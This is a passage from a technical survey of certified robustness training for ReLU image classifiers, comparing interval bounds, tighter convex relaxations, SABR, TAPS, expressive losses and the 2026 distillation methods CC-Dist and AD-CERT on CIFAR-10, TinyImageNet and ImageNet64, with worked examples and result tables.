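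| IBP | Small network, MNIST | Titan Xp | Time per epoch, Gowal and colleagues | 2.3 |
| IBP | Four networks, CIFAR-10 | Four GTX 1080 Ti | Time per epoch, Xu and colleagues | 1.9–2.5 |
| IBP | Four networks, TinyImageNet | Four GTX 1080 Ti | Time per epoch, Xu and colleagues | 2.0–3.1 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | The two CIFAR-10 networks that fitted in memory | Four GTX 1080 Ti | Time per epoch with the backward pass, Xu and colleagues | 4.7 and 9.0 |
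| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Four networks, CIFAR-10 | Four GTX 1080 Ti | Time per epoch with the backward pass, Xu and colleagues | 2.8–4.1 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Four networks, TinyImageNet | Four GTX 1080 Ti | Time per epoch with the backward pass, Xu and colleagues | 2.9–4.8 |

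## Why do looser bounds often train better networks?

Interval arithmetic certifies very little about a network trained in the standard way. Yet networks trained on interval bounds often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter relaxations. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured both effects on a small convolutional network for MNIST in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

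They first counted how many test images each relaxation could certify on a network with standard training, at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The area under the resulting curve is the average certified radius, with each radius capped at 0.07. They then trained the same architecture once with each relaxation and used that same relaxation to certify the trained network at ε = 0.3.

| Relaxation | Average certified radius, standard training | Certified accuracy after training on the relaxation |
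|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.007 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid box | 0.018 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.022 | 75.4% |
| Convex bound with fixed slopes | 0.030 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 70.2% |

The hybrid box encloses each unstable ReLU in a box, as intervals do, but keeps the exact equations of the linear layers and the stable units. CROWN-IBP here uses its backward pass throughout training instead of gradually switching to plain IBP.

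Interval bounds gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and interval bounds reached 40.4%.

Training with the hybrid box gave worse results than training with intervals in all six combinations, even though the hybrid box is at least as tight on every network. With a perfect optimiser, it would have done at least as well, because it certifies everything that intervals certify, including on the best network that interval training could find. The problem must therefore arise in the search for good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues trace it to two properties of the training loss.

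### Jumps in the bound

A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the unit is unstable, and its input ranges from ℓ = w − 1 to u = w + 1. The lowest output is always 1, because the ReLU is 0 for some x.

CROWN picks the unit's lower line by comparing u with −ℓ. If w is negative, u is smaller, so CROWN uses z ≥ 0 and gets the exact bound, 1. If w is positive, it uses z ≥ x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero, although the network barely changes.

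| w | True minimum | Intervals | CROWN | Fixed slope u/(u − ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Such a drop does not show up in the gradient. At w = −0.01 the CROWN bound is flat, so any other loss term that decreases as w increases can move the weight past the drop. At w = 0.01 gradient descent increases w further, although decreasing it by 0.02 would restore the exact bound.

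The hybrid box's bound jumps at a different place, where a unit becomes always on. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, which is always zero. Just below w = 1, the hybrid box lets each unit vary independently between 0 and almost 2, so its lower bound is close to −2. At w = 1 both units become linear and cancel, so the bound jumps to 0.

Interval bounds and the fixed-slope bound have no jumps. The fixed slope approaches 1 as ℓ rises to zero and 0 as u falls to zero, so it matches the rules for stable units at both limits.

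### Sensitivity to the weights

The fixed-slope bound is continuous, but training with it still produced one of the worst networks. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the bound's sensitivity, meaning how complicated it becomes as a function of the weights.

Suppose the first-layer weights all shift by δ along some fixed direction. Interval bounds are then piecewise linear in δ, because the later layers only add the bounds, multiply them by constants and clip them at zero. With fixed slopes, u/(u − ℓ) is a fraction that contains δ, and each later layer multiplies and adds such fractions. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the polynomials in the final fraction can have degree up to 60,000. For CROWN-IBP, which takes ℓ and u from interval bounds, the degree is at most 20,100.

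Those degrees are upper limits, so they show only that the loss surface could be very rugged. In one illustration on a randomly initialised network, gradient steps on the fixed-slope bound got stuck at a poor local optimum. Steps on the interval bound ended at a higher value, even though that bound was looser everywhere along the path.

The comparison of five relaxations cannot identify the cause, because intervals are both the loosest and the best behaved of the five. Jovanović and colleagues separated these properties better in a further experiment, where they deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU. They added either a constant ω at both ends or a varying amount, at most ω, that jumps as the interval's limits move. The jumping version is tighter.

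With ω = 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. The jumping version reached 78.3% with one jump per unit change in a limit, but only 24.9% with 300 jumps. With ω = 0.01, all versions scored between 85.4% and 86.2%. Tightness therefore helps training, but frequent large jumps can outweigh the benefit.

None of the simple repairs to the relaxation trained better networks than intervals did. If CROWN always uses the rising line z ≥ ẑ, the jump at u = −ℓ disappears, but a new one appears at u = 0, where the unit becomes always off and its relaxation switches to z = 0. Keeping the rising line for always-off units too removes the new jump but makes the bound much looser.

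### How training makes intervals tight

Jumps and sensitivity explain why tight relaxations train badly, but they don't explain why training with loose intervals works well. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that interval training changes the network until its interval bounds are no longer loose.

Their measure, propagation tightness, is the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the interval bounds. For two linear layers without ReLUs, the two radii are

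true radius = ε × (row sums of |W₂W₁|),
interval radius = ε × (row sums of |W₂||W₁|).

The calculation of the true radius takes the absolute value only after any positive and negative terms have cancelled. If the hidden units are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and the output is their sum, the output is 2x₁. At ε = 1 its true radius is 2 and its interval radius is 4, so the tightness, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.5. For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues compute this ratio for a ball around an example that is so small that no ReLU changes state inside it.

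Interval bounds are exact only if nothing cancels, which requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. For paths through any one hidden unit, this sign is the product of two signs, one set by which input the path starts from and the other by which output it ends at. The product must be the same for every hidden unit. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input-output signs can therefore be chosen freely. Such a network could not have x₁ + x₂ as one output and x₁ − x₂ as another.

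Untrained networks are far from this condition. With random weights and 500 hidden units, the expected tightness of two linear layers is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights does not change the tightness, because it scales both radii by the same factor. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore stops the intervals from exploding without making them tighter in this sense.

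Mao and colleagues prove that the part of the interval loss due to the perturbation pushes tightness up in linear networks, under some technical assumptions. Measurements on a four-layer ReLU network for CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The table includes COLT, a 2020 method that searches for counterexamples within a convex relaxation and uses no interval bounds. Its accuracy figures come from earlier publications.

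| Training | ε | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training makes the interval bounds nearly exact at a radius of 8/255, but the sign restrictions regularise the network strongly and lower its ordinary accuracy. IBP has higher certified accuracy than COLT at that radius, whereas at 2/255 COLT leads by more than nine points with a tightness below 0.01. A network can therefore be certifiably robust without tight interval bounds, provided that the verifier uses a more precise method than intervals.

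The same account explains the preference for wide networks of moderate depth. Adding layers loosens the initial bounds much faster than adding width does, so training has to regularise a deeper network more strongly. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers, but it kept rising with width, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

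### Smoothing the loss

Tighter bounds sometimes train better networks even with ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training with either random projections or CROWN-IBP gave lower certified error than Gowal and colleagues obtained with interval bounds. If jumps and ruggedness in the loss explain why tight relaxations do worse in other cases, a smoother loss should produce more exceptions.

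Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.

In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the averaged CROWN bound is about 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.27 at w = 0.1. The bound now changes gradually instead of jumping, and its gradient leads towards the better weights. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss is infinitely differentiable as long as the original does not grow too fast. The choice of σ matters because too little noise leaves the bad local minima in place and too much flattens the good ones.

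Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network. One approximation, PGPE, draws 128 random directions, evaluates the loss a small step forwards and backwards along each, and moves the weights towards lower loss without ever differentiating the bound. Balauca and colleagues used PGPE on networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters and certified every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier. The table gives certified accuracy.

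| Task | ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, intervals give the best result in every row, so certifying each network with its own training relaxation does not explain the paradox. With PGPE, DeepPoly gives the best result in every row, but it beats interval training with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii. The PGPE runs also start from adversarially trained networks, which may have put intervals at a disadvantage because, according to Mao and colleagues, such networks have extremely loose interval bounds.

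For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues smooth the gradient by averaging it over two randomly shifted copies of the weights, a method called RGS. On a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with intervals, 53.16% with DeepPoly and ordinary gradients, and 54.91% with DeepPoly and RGS. Most of the gain over intervals therefore came from DeepPoly's tighter relaxation. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, certified accuracy was 13.92% with intervals and 19.73% with DeepPoly and RGS.

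The theorem also explains these gains less well than it seems to, because averaging gradients differs from taking the gradient of an average when the loss has jumps. At w = 0 in the one-weight example, the CROWN bound has gradient 0 on one side and 1 on the other. RGS would average these to 0.5 and increase w, but the averaged bound improves as w decreases. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS has no guarantee for discontinuous losses.

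Interval training keeps its advantage at large radii. On the same CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 8/255, it gave 29.12%, while DeepPoly with RGS gave 25.25%. Starting RGS from the interval-trained network raised the DeepPoly result only to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations require stronger regularisation than a tight relaxation provides, which fits the tightness measurements of Mao and colleagues.

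Training on DeepPoly also takes much more compute than interval training. A complete interval run on this network took one hour on a single Nvidia L4 graphics card. RGS took 2.2 card-hours per epoch, or about 350 for the 160-epoch schedule, and PGPE would have needed an estimated 48 card-hours per epoch. RGS itself only doubles the compute per step, so most of the increase comes from DeepPoly.

This limits the size of the networks. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Balauca and colleagues trained with DeepPoly and RGS has 1.25 million parameters and reached 59.34% at ε = 2/255. An interval-trained network with 17.2 million parameters reached only 55.99%, but a method that combines intervals with attacks reached 63.24% on the larger network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the leading methods still build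 on intervals.

### Which functions each relaxation can analyse exactly

Better optimisation would help little if tight relaxations ruled out good networks anyway. Baader and colleagues therefore asked which continuous piecewise linear functions a ReLU network of any size can compute while still letting a given relaxation find the exact output range for every box of inputs.

For functions of one input, tighter relaxations can handle more. Intervals manage every function that only rises or only falls, but not, for example, |x|. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) traces such failures to networks that give the same output at separate inputs. A classifier that puts −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other has to do this. Suppose its score is

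1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

with a positive score for the class of 0. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, the true lowest score is 0.4. Intervals let both ReLUs equal 0.6 at once and give −0.2, so the proof fails. The upper edges of the two triangles add up to exactly 0.6, so the triangle relaxation gives 0.4.

The triangle relaxation and DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope can both give exact bounds for every convex function of one input, but the triangle relaxation allows more choices of weights. A convex function with ten straight pieces has nine bends, each produced by a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of directions, while DeepPoly with the flat lower line is exact for only one network of this form.

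With two inputs, even the triangle fails on the maximum of x and y. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). For inputs between 0 and 1, the upper edge of the triangle gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. As noted earlier, no other ReLU network avoids the problem. The proof by Baader and colleagues uses the fact that, around some point on the line x = y, every ReLU in a finite network either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Within that neighbourhood, the whole network can be replaced by one with a single ReLU of the kind above, without loosening the analysis, and that simpler network is still inexact.

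Relaxing a ReLU jointly with the other values in its layer solves this case. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* shows that such a relaxation adds the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. Adding layers that clip the output to its true range makes the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation exact for any ReLU network, but this requires knowing that range in advance.

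Without those layers, joint relaxations can fail. Suppose the reachable values of two hidden units include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which every convex enclosure contains. If the remaining layers compute |z₁ − 1| + |z₂ − 1|, the lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum can be 1. A relaxation that spans several layers at once can avoid this error, but if it spans only a fixed fraction of the layers, however close to all of them, the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks.

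These theorems do not limit the certified accuracy of image classifiers. They concern bounds that must be exact on every box, whereas a certificate needs only a positive margin on small balls around particular images. The triangle bound for the maximum is exact on any ball that stays on one side of the line x = y, and elsewhere the certificate still holds if the margin is larger than the error. Baader and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem that for every continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it and has interval bounds as close to the true range as desired. Even interval bounds could therefore certify an accurate classifier in principle, though the network might have to be extremely large.

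Baader and colleagues hypothesise that, for networks of practical size, a tighter relaxation leaves more good settings of the weights available. Their count of 512 networks against one supports this for a single input, and the DeepPoly results at small radii are consistent with it for images. Neither result shows that gradient descent will find those settings at large radii. Training on relaxations of several units together might do better still, but existing certified training relaxes one unit at a time, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* leaves a practical algorithm to future work.

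## What do today's methods train on, and what do they achieve?

Since 2022, the best certified ReLU networks have been trained on losses between the loss at an attacked image and the loss computed from interval bounds. Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to certify but misclassify many ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks classify far more of those images correctly, but verifiers can usually prove very little about them.

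### Small boxes

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which applies interval arithmetic to a small part of the perturbation ball:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and set the radius of the small box to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD to find a high-loss input in the ball.
3. If that input is too close to the edge of the ball, move it inwards until a box of radius τ around it fits inside.
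4. Pass the small box through the network by interval arithmetic and insert the resulting margin bounds into the loss.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

In the two-unit example, with ε = 1 and λ = 0.2, PGD can end at the worst-case input (1, 0). Step 3 moves this point to (0.8, 0), so the small box covers x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2. Both hidden units then lie between 0.4 and 1.2, and interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 3.5 − 2.4 = 1.1. The resulting loss is 0.29, much closer to the true worst case of 0.20 than the 0.97 that interval arithmetic gives over the whole ball.

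Shrinking the box reduces the error more than proportionally. A linear layer multiplies the radius of a box by a fixed factor, usually between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured. But they prove that the average output radius of a ReLU grows faster than in proportion to the input radius when input intervals with negative centres are more common than those with positive ones. This applies to trained networks, which have more units off than on. For example, if a unit's input interval is centred at −1, the unit stays off with radius 0.5 and its output has zero width, but with radius 2 its output ranges from 0 to 1.

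### Attacks on the later layers

*TAPS* (2023) splits the network into two parts. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs of the early layers, which gives a box of intermediate values, and PGD then searches this box for the point that gives the highest loss after the remaining layers. The box is too large, which overestimates the worst-case loss, but PGD can underestimate it by missing the worst point, so the two errors partly cancel. What the paper calls a gradient connector links the two parts so that they can be trained together. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

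This takes a lot of computation because TAPS runs a separate attack for every class. In the cost formula that Melis and colleagues give, a training step takes

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t),

where T is the time for a standard step, t is the part of T spent on the early layers, K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps. With ten classes, eight attack steps and a split halfway through the computation, that is 46 times as long as a standard step. Methods that combine one attack on the whole network with one interval pass take about ten times as long.

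### A dial between the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that the details of such combinations matter less than a property they share, expressivity. They call a family of losses expressive if raising a single number α from 0 to 1 increases the loss continuously from its value at the attacked image to its value at the interval bounds. SABR has this property, with λ as α.

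To test the idea, they built three very simple expressive losses. Let L(m) be the cross-entropy for a list of margins m, m_adv the margins at the attacked image and m_IBP the interval bounds on the margins. The losses are

CC-IBP: L((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP),
MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·L(m_adv) + α·L(m_IBP),
Exp-IBP: L(m_adv)^(1 − α) · L(m_IBP)^α.

CC-IBP mixes the margins, MTL-IBP mixes the losses and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses. MTL-IBP resembles the mixture that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, but it replaces the ordinary loss with the loss at an attacked image, and the mixing weight α is a setting to tune instead of a schedule.

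In the two-unit example, the worst attack gives a margin of 1.5 and the intervals give −0.5. The three losses are then as follows.

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The best α depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise between standard and certified accuracy near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, the best α was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, because interval bounds on a lightly regularised network are very loose. If the attacked margin is 2 and the interval bound is −100, CC-IBP with α = 0.01 computes the loss at a margin of 0.98.

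Raising α puts more weight on the interval loss, which steadily lowers standard accuracy. The accuracy that branch and bound can certify often rises at first, because the network becomes easier to verify, and then falls because the network misclassifies more inputs.

The four losses perform about equally well when tuned carefully. The best earlier result for SABR on TinyImageNet was 28.97% standard and 21.36% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves and reached 38.68% and 25.85% with a network half as wide. This supports their view that being able to adjust α matters more than the exact formula. It also means that published comparisons partly reflect how much tuning each method received.

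### The guarantee comes after training

For α below 1, none of these losses is guaranteed to upper-bound the worst-case loss. In the two-unit example, suppose PGD starts at (−0.5, 0). Both hidden units are off there, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at that point. SABR with λ = 0.2 then propagates a small box in which both units stay off, giving a training loss of 0.03, although the worst-case loss is 0.20.

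Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter therefore does not apply to the loss that these methods minimise. The guarantee comes from a verifier, which bounds the margins over the whole ball after training. As with random projections, an unsound training loss does not weaken the final certificates, but a low training loss no longer shows that even the training images are robust. Melis and colleagues average the weights over the later part of training, partly because an unsound loss is unreliable for choosing which version of the network to keep.

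In some settings, even the lower end of the range is not a true lower bound. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma runs the attack over a ball 2.1 times as wide as the one being certified, so the attacked image can have a higher loss than any image in the smaller ball.

A training loss closer to the true worst case should, intuitively, give a better network. *TAPS* reports both the most precise estimates of the worst-case loss and the highest certified accuracy in its comparison. De Palma and colleagues tested this intuition by training on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and keeping the rest for evaluation. They approximated the true worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 held-out images.

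The networks whose training loss came closest to this reference did not have the best combination of standard and worst-case loss. At 2/255, the better networks had training losses above the reference, and therefore above the true worst case, since the reference is an upper bound. At 8/255, the better networks had training losses below the reference, which is harder to interpret because the reference may be higher than the true worst case. The 2/255 result alone shows that a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss does not always train a better network.

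### CC-Dist: copying a teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network that is more accurate than any certified network of the same design, but its robustness is mostly impossible to verify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer. Both networks have the same seven-layer architecture. Training takes these steps:

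1. Train the teacher against ten-step PGD, then freeze its weights.
2. For each training image, attack the student and record its features h_adv at the attacked image.
3. Compute lower and upper interval bounds on the student's features over the whole ball.
4. Mix each bound with the attacked features: (1 − α)·h_adv + α·(lower bound), and the same for the upper bound.
5. For each feature, find which mixed end is farther from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image. Square that distance, and add up the squares over all features.
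6. Multiply the sum by 5/w, where w is the number of features, add it to the CC-IBP loss and update the student.

Suppose a feature equals 1 in the teacher and 0.8 in the attacked student, and its interval bounds are 0 and 3. With α = 0.5, the mixed bounds are 0.4 and 1.9, and the penalty is (1.9 − 1)² = 0.81. With α = 0.01, the mixed bounds are 0.79 and 0.82, so the penalty is about 0.04 and depends almost entirely on the attacked features. The same α controls both parts of the loss.

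De Palma compared CC-Dist with plain CC-IBP over six training runs each. CC-Dist raised standard accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on the four benchmarks. Certified accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points on three of them and hardly changed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the confidence intervals overlap.

The teacher has to be robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 64.60% with a robust teacher, 63.50% without a teacher, and 62.52% with a teacher from standard training. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer residual teacher produced a worse student than a seven-layer teacher, despite having higher standard accuracy (50.90% versus 47.18%). However, the residual teacher had trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the seven-layer teacher.

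### AD-CERT: copying a teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features:

1. Run the frozen teacher on the unperturbed image to get a probability p for each class.
2. Attack the student with PGD and compute its probabilities q at the attacked image.
3. Measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero only if the two lists agree.
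4. Compute the student's interval loss over the whole ball.
5. Minimise (1 − α)·(mismatch) + α·(interval loss).

The first term replaces the attack loss of MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues show that the new term's gradient equals that of adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Ordinary adversarial training can always lower its loss by increasing the true class's margin, whereas the mismatch in AD-CERT is smallest at a finite margin. Between classes i and j, that margin is log(pᵢ/pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%, the target margin is log 3, or about 1.1.

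AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss, because the mismatch is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it behaves similarly. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised standard accuracy, and certified accuracy rose up to a point before dropping sharply.

Over three runs each on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%. MTL-IBP's results varied more between runs (±0.90, compared with ±0.15 for AD-CERT), so AD-CERT seems more consistent, but there is only weak evidence that its certified accuracy is higher on average.

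### Accuracies in 2026

Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist rows are De Palma's averages over six runs. The other rows are single results that De Palma or Melis and colleagues report, many of them from earlier publications.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | ImageNet64, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
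| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 15.96 / 6.13 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 20.33 / 12.39 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 | – |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 26.41 / 13.56 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 28.62 / 14.12 |
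| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | – |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |

Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on the three benchmarks where Melis and colleagues tested it, and CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy on all four. On MNIST, AD-CERT improves only slightly on plain IBP. It certifies 98.53% of test images at ε = 0.1 and 93.98% at ε = 0.3, compared with 98.26% and 93.80% for IBP.

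On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best single network of 2018 reached 68.28% standard and 53.89% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT improves on both by about 11 points. AD-CERT also exceeds Wong and colleagues' 2018 cascade of residual networks, which had 64.07% standard and 63.59% certified accuracy, by 15 points and 1.5 points respectively. However, the cascade's guarantee has the gap described earlier, which the single network's does not.

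At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved for years. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with plain IBP in 2021, and AD-CERT is less than one point higher. A better verifier could add at most 0.85 points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy, because the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 36.69%. At 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39%, which is 3.3 points above the certified figure.

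### What a certificate costs in accuracy

De Palma's comparison of CC-Dist students with their teachers measures more directly how much performance is lost in exchange for certification. The certified figures in this table cover only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers.

| Benchmark | Network | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
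|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

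On the full ImageNet64 test set, the same student has a certified accuracy of 13.96%, more than twice the figure in the table, so the small sample is not always representative.

At 2/255, a user gives up 6.7 points of standard accuracy and 2.6 points of accuracy under attack in return for proofs on most images. At 8/255, the user gives up 23 points of standard accuracy. The teachers' certified accuracy is low because the verifier could not determine in the time allowed whether they were robust, so it doesn't mean that they are fragile. The TinyImageNet teacher is an exception, since it is certifiable on 17.4% of the images. Melis and colleagues list certified accuracies of about zero for all their teachers, including the one for TinyImageNet, but they tried only the first ten images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

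### SortNet and the larger radius

SortNet, a 2022 design without ReLUs, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%. It builds on units that compute the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a stored point. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by at most ε changes this distance by at most ε. The class scores also change by at most ε, so the network is 1-Lipschitz and any prediction with a margin above 2ε is certified.

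Verification is trivial for a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such designs, points out that computing a certificate then takes only one forward pass. An ordinary feed-forward ReLU network also has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after training, so the design has to fix it in advance.

SortNet has this advantage only at the larger radius. On the other three benchmarks, it is well behind the best ReLU networks on both measures. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at radii like 8/255. The lack of progress there since 2021 is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it. Whether distillation onto 1-Lipschitz networks would work is still an open question.

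### A disputed result

De Palma reports an average certified accuracy of 64.43% (95% confidence interval ±0.24) for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in CTBench, a shared software library for certified training, and got 59.80%. In the same comparison, AD-CERT reached 65.20%, slightly more than in their main results. On TinyImageNet, the retrained CC-Dist reached 23.57%, four points below De Palma's average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two CC-Dist results differed by only half a point.

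At 2/255, the rerun's standard accuracy was 81.04% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.97%, both within a point of De Palma's averages. But the verifier proved the network robust on a smaller share of images, so the disagreement is about how verifiable the network is.

Melis and colleagues used the same α and weight penalty as De Palma, and they name the teacher as the main remaining difference. They concede that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. Using four different teachers changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy by only about one point, but they tested this at 8/255, where the two groups' results nearly agree. The groups also used different verification software and different rules for batch normalisation, which affects the interval bounds during training. De Palma has released sample trained networks, so running one verifier on networks from both groups could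 show whether training or verification is responsible for the gap.

Until somebody does this, AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is uncertain. It is 5.4 points based on the rerun and about 0.65 points based on De Palma's own figures.

### Tuning on the test images

A lead of 0.65 points is also hard to interpret because of how researchers choose their settings. De Palma and colleagues state that they tuned directly on the evaluation sets, which they call seemingly standard practice. De Palma did the same in 2026 to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. If someone trains ten networks with different values of α and reports the best test result, part of that result is luck. Even without such selection, a 65% accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

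This makes certified accuracy on the test set an optimistic estimate of certified accuracy on new images, though it does not invalidate any certificate. The bias could explain differences of a few tenths of a point between recent methods, but not the large differences in the table, such as the nine points between IBP and AD-CERT at 2/255.

### Training and verification times

De Palma ran each experiment on a single graphics card, but the type of card varied between runs. Training took from about 5 hours on CIFAR-10 to about 4 days on ImageNet64. Verification took from less than 8 hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days on ImageNet64. The CC-Dist rows below come from separate measurements on an Nvidia RTX 8000, with verification times extrapolated from the first 500 test images. Melis and colleagues measured AD-CERT on part of an Nvidia A100, mostly with ready-made teacher networks.

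| Method | Benchmark | Training the teacher | Training the student | Verifying the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
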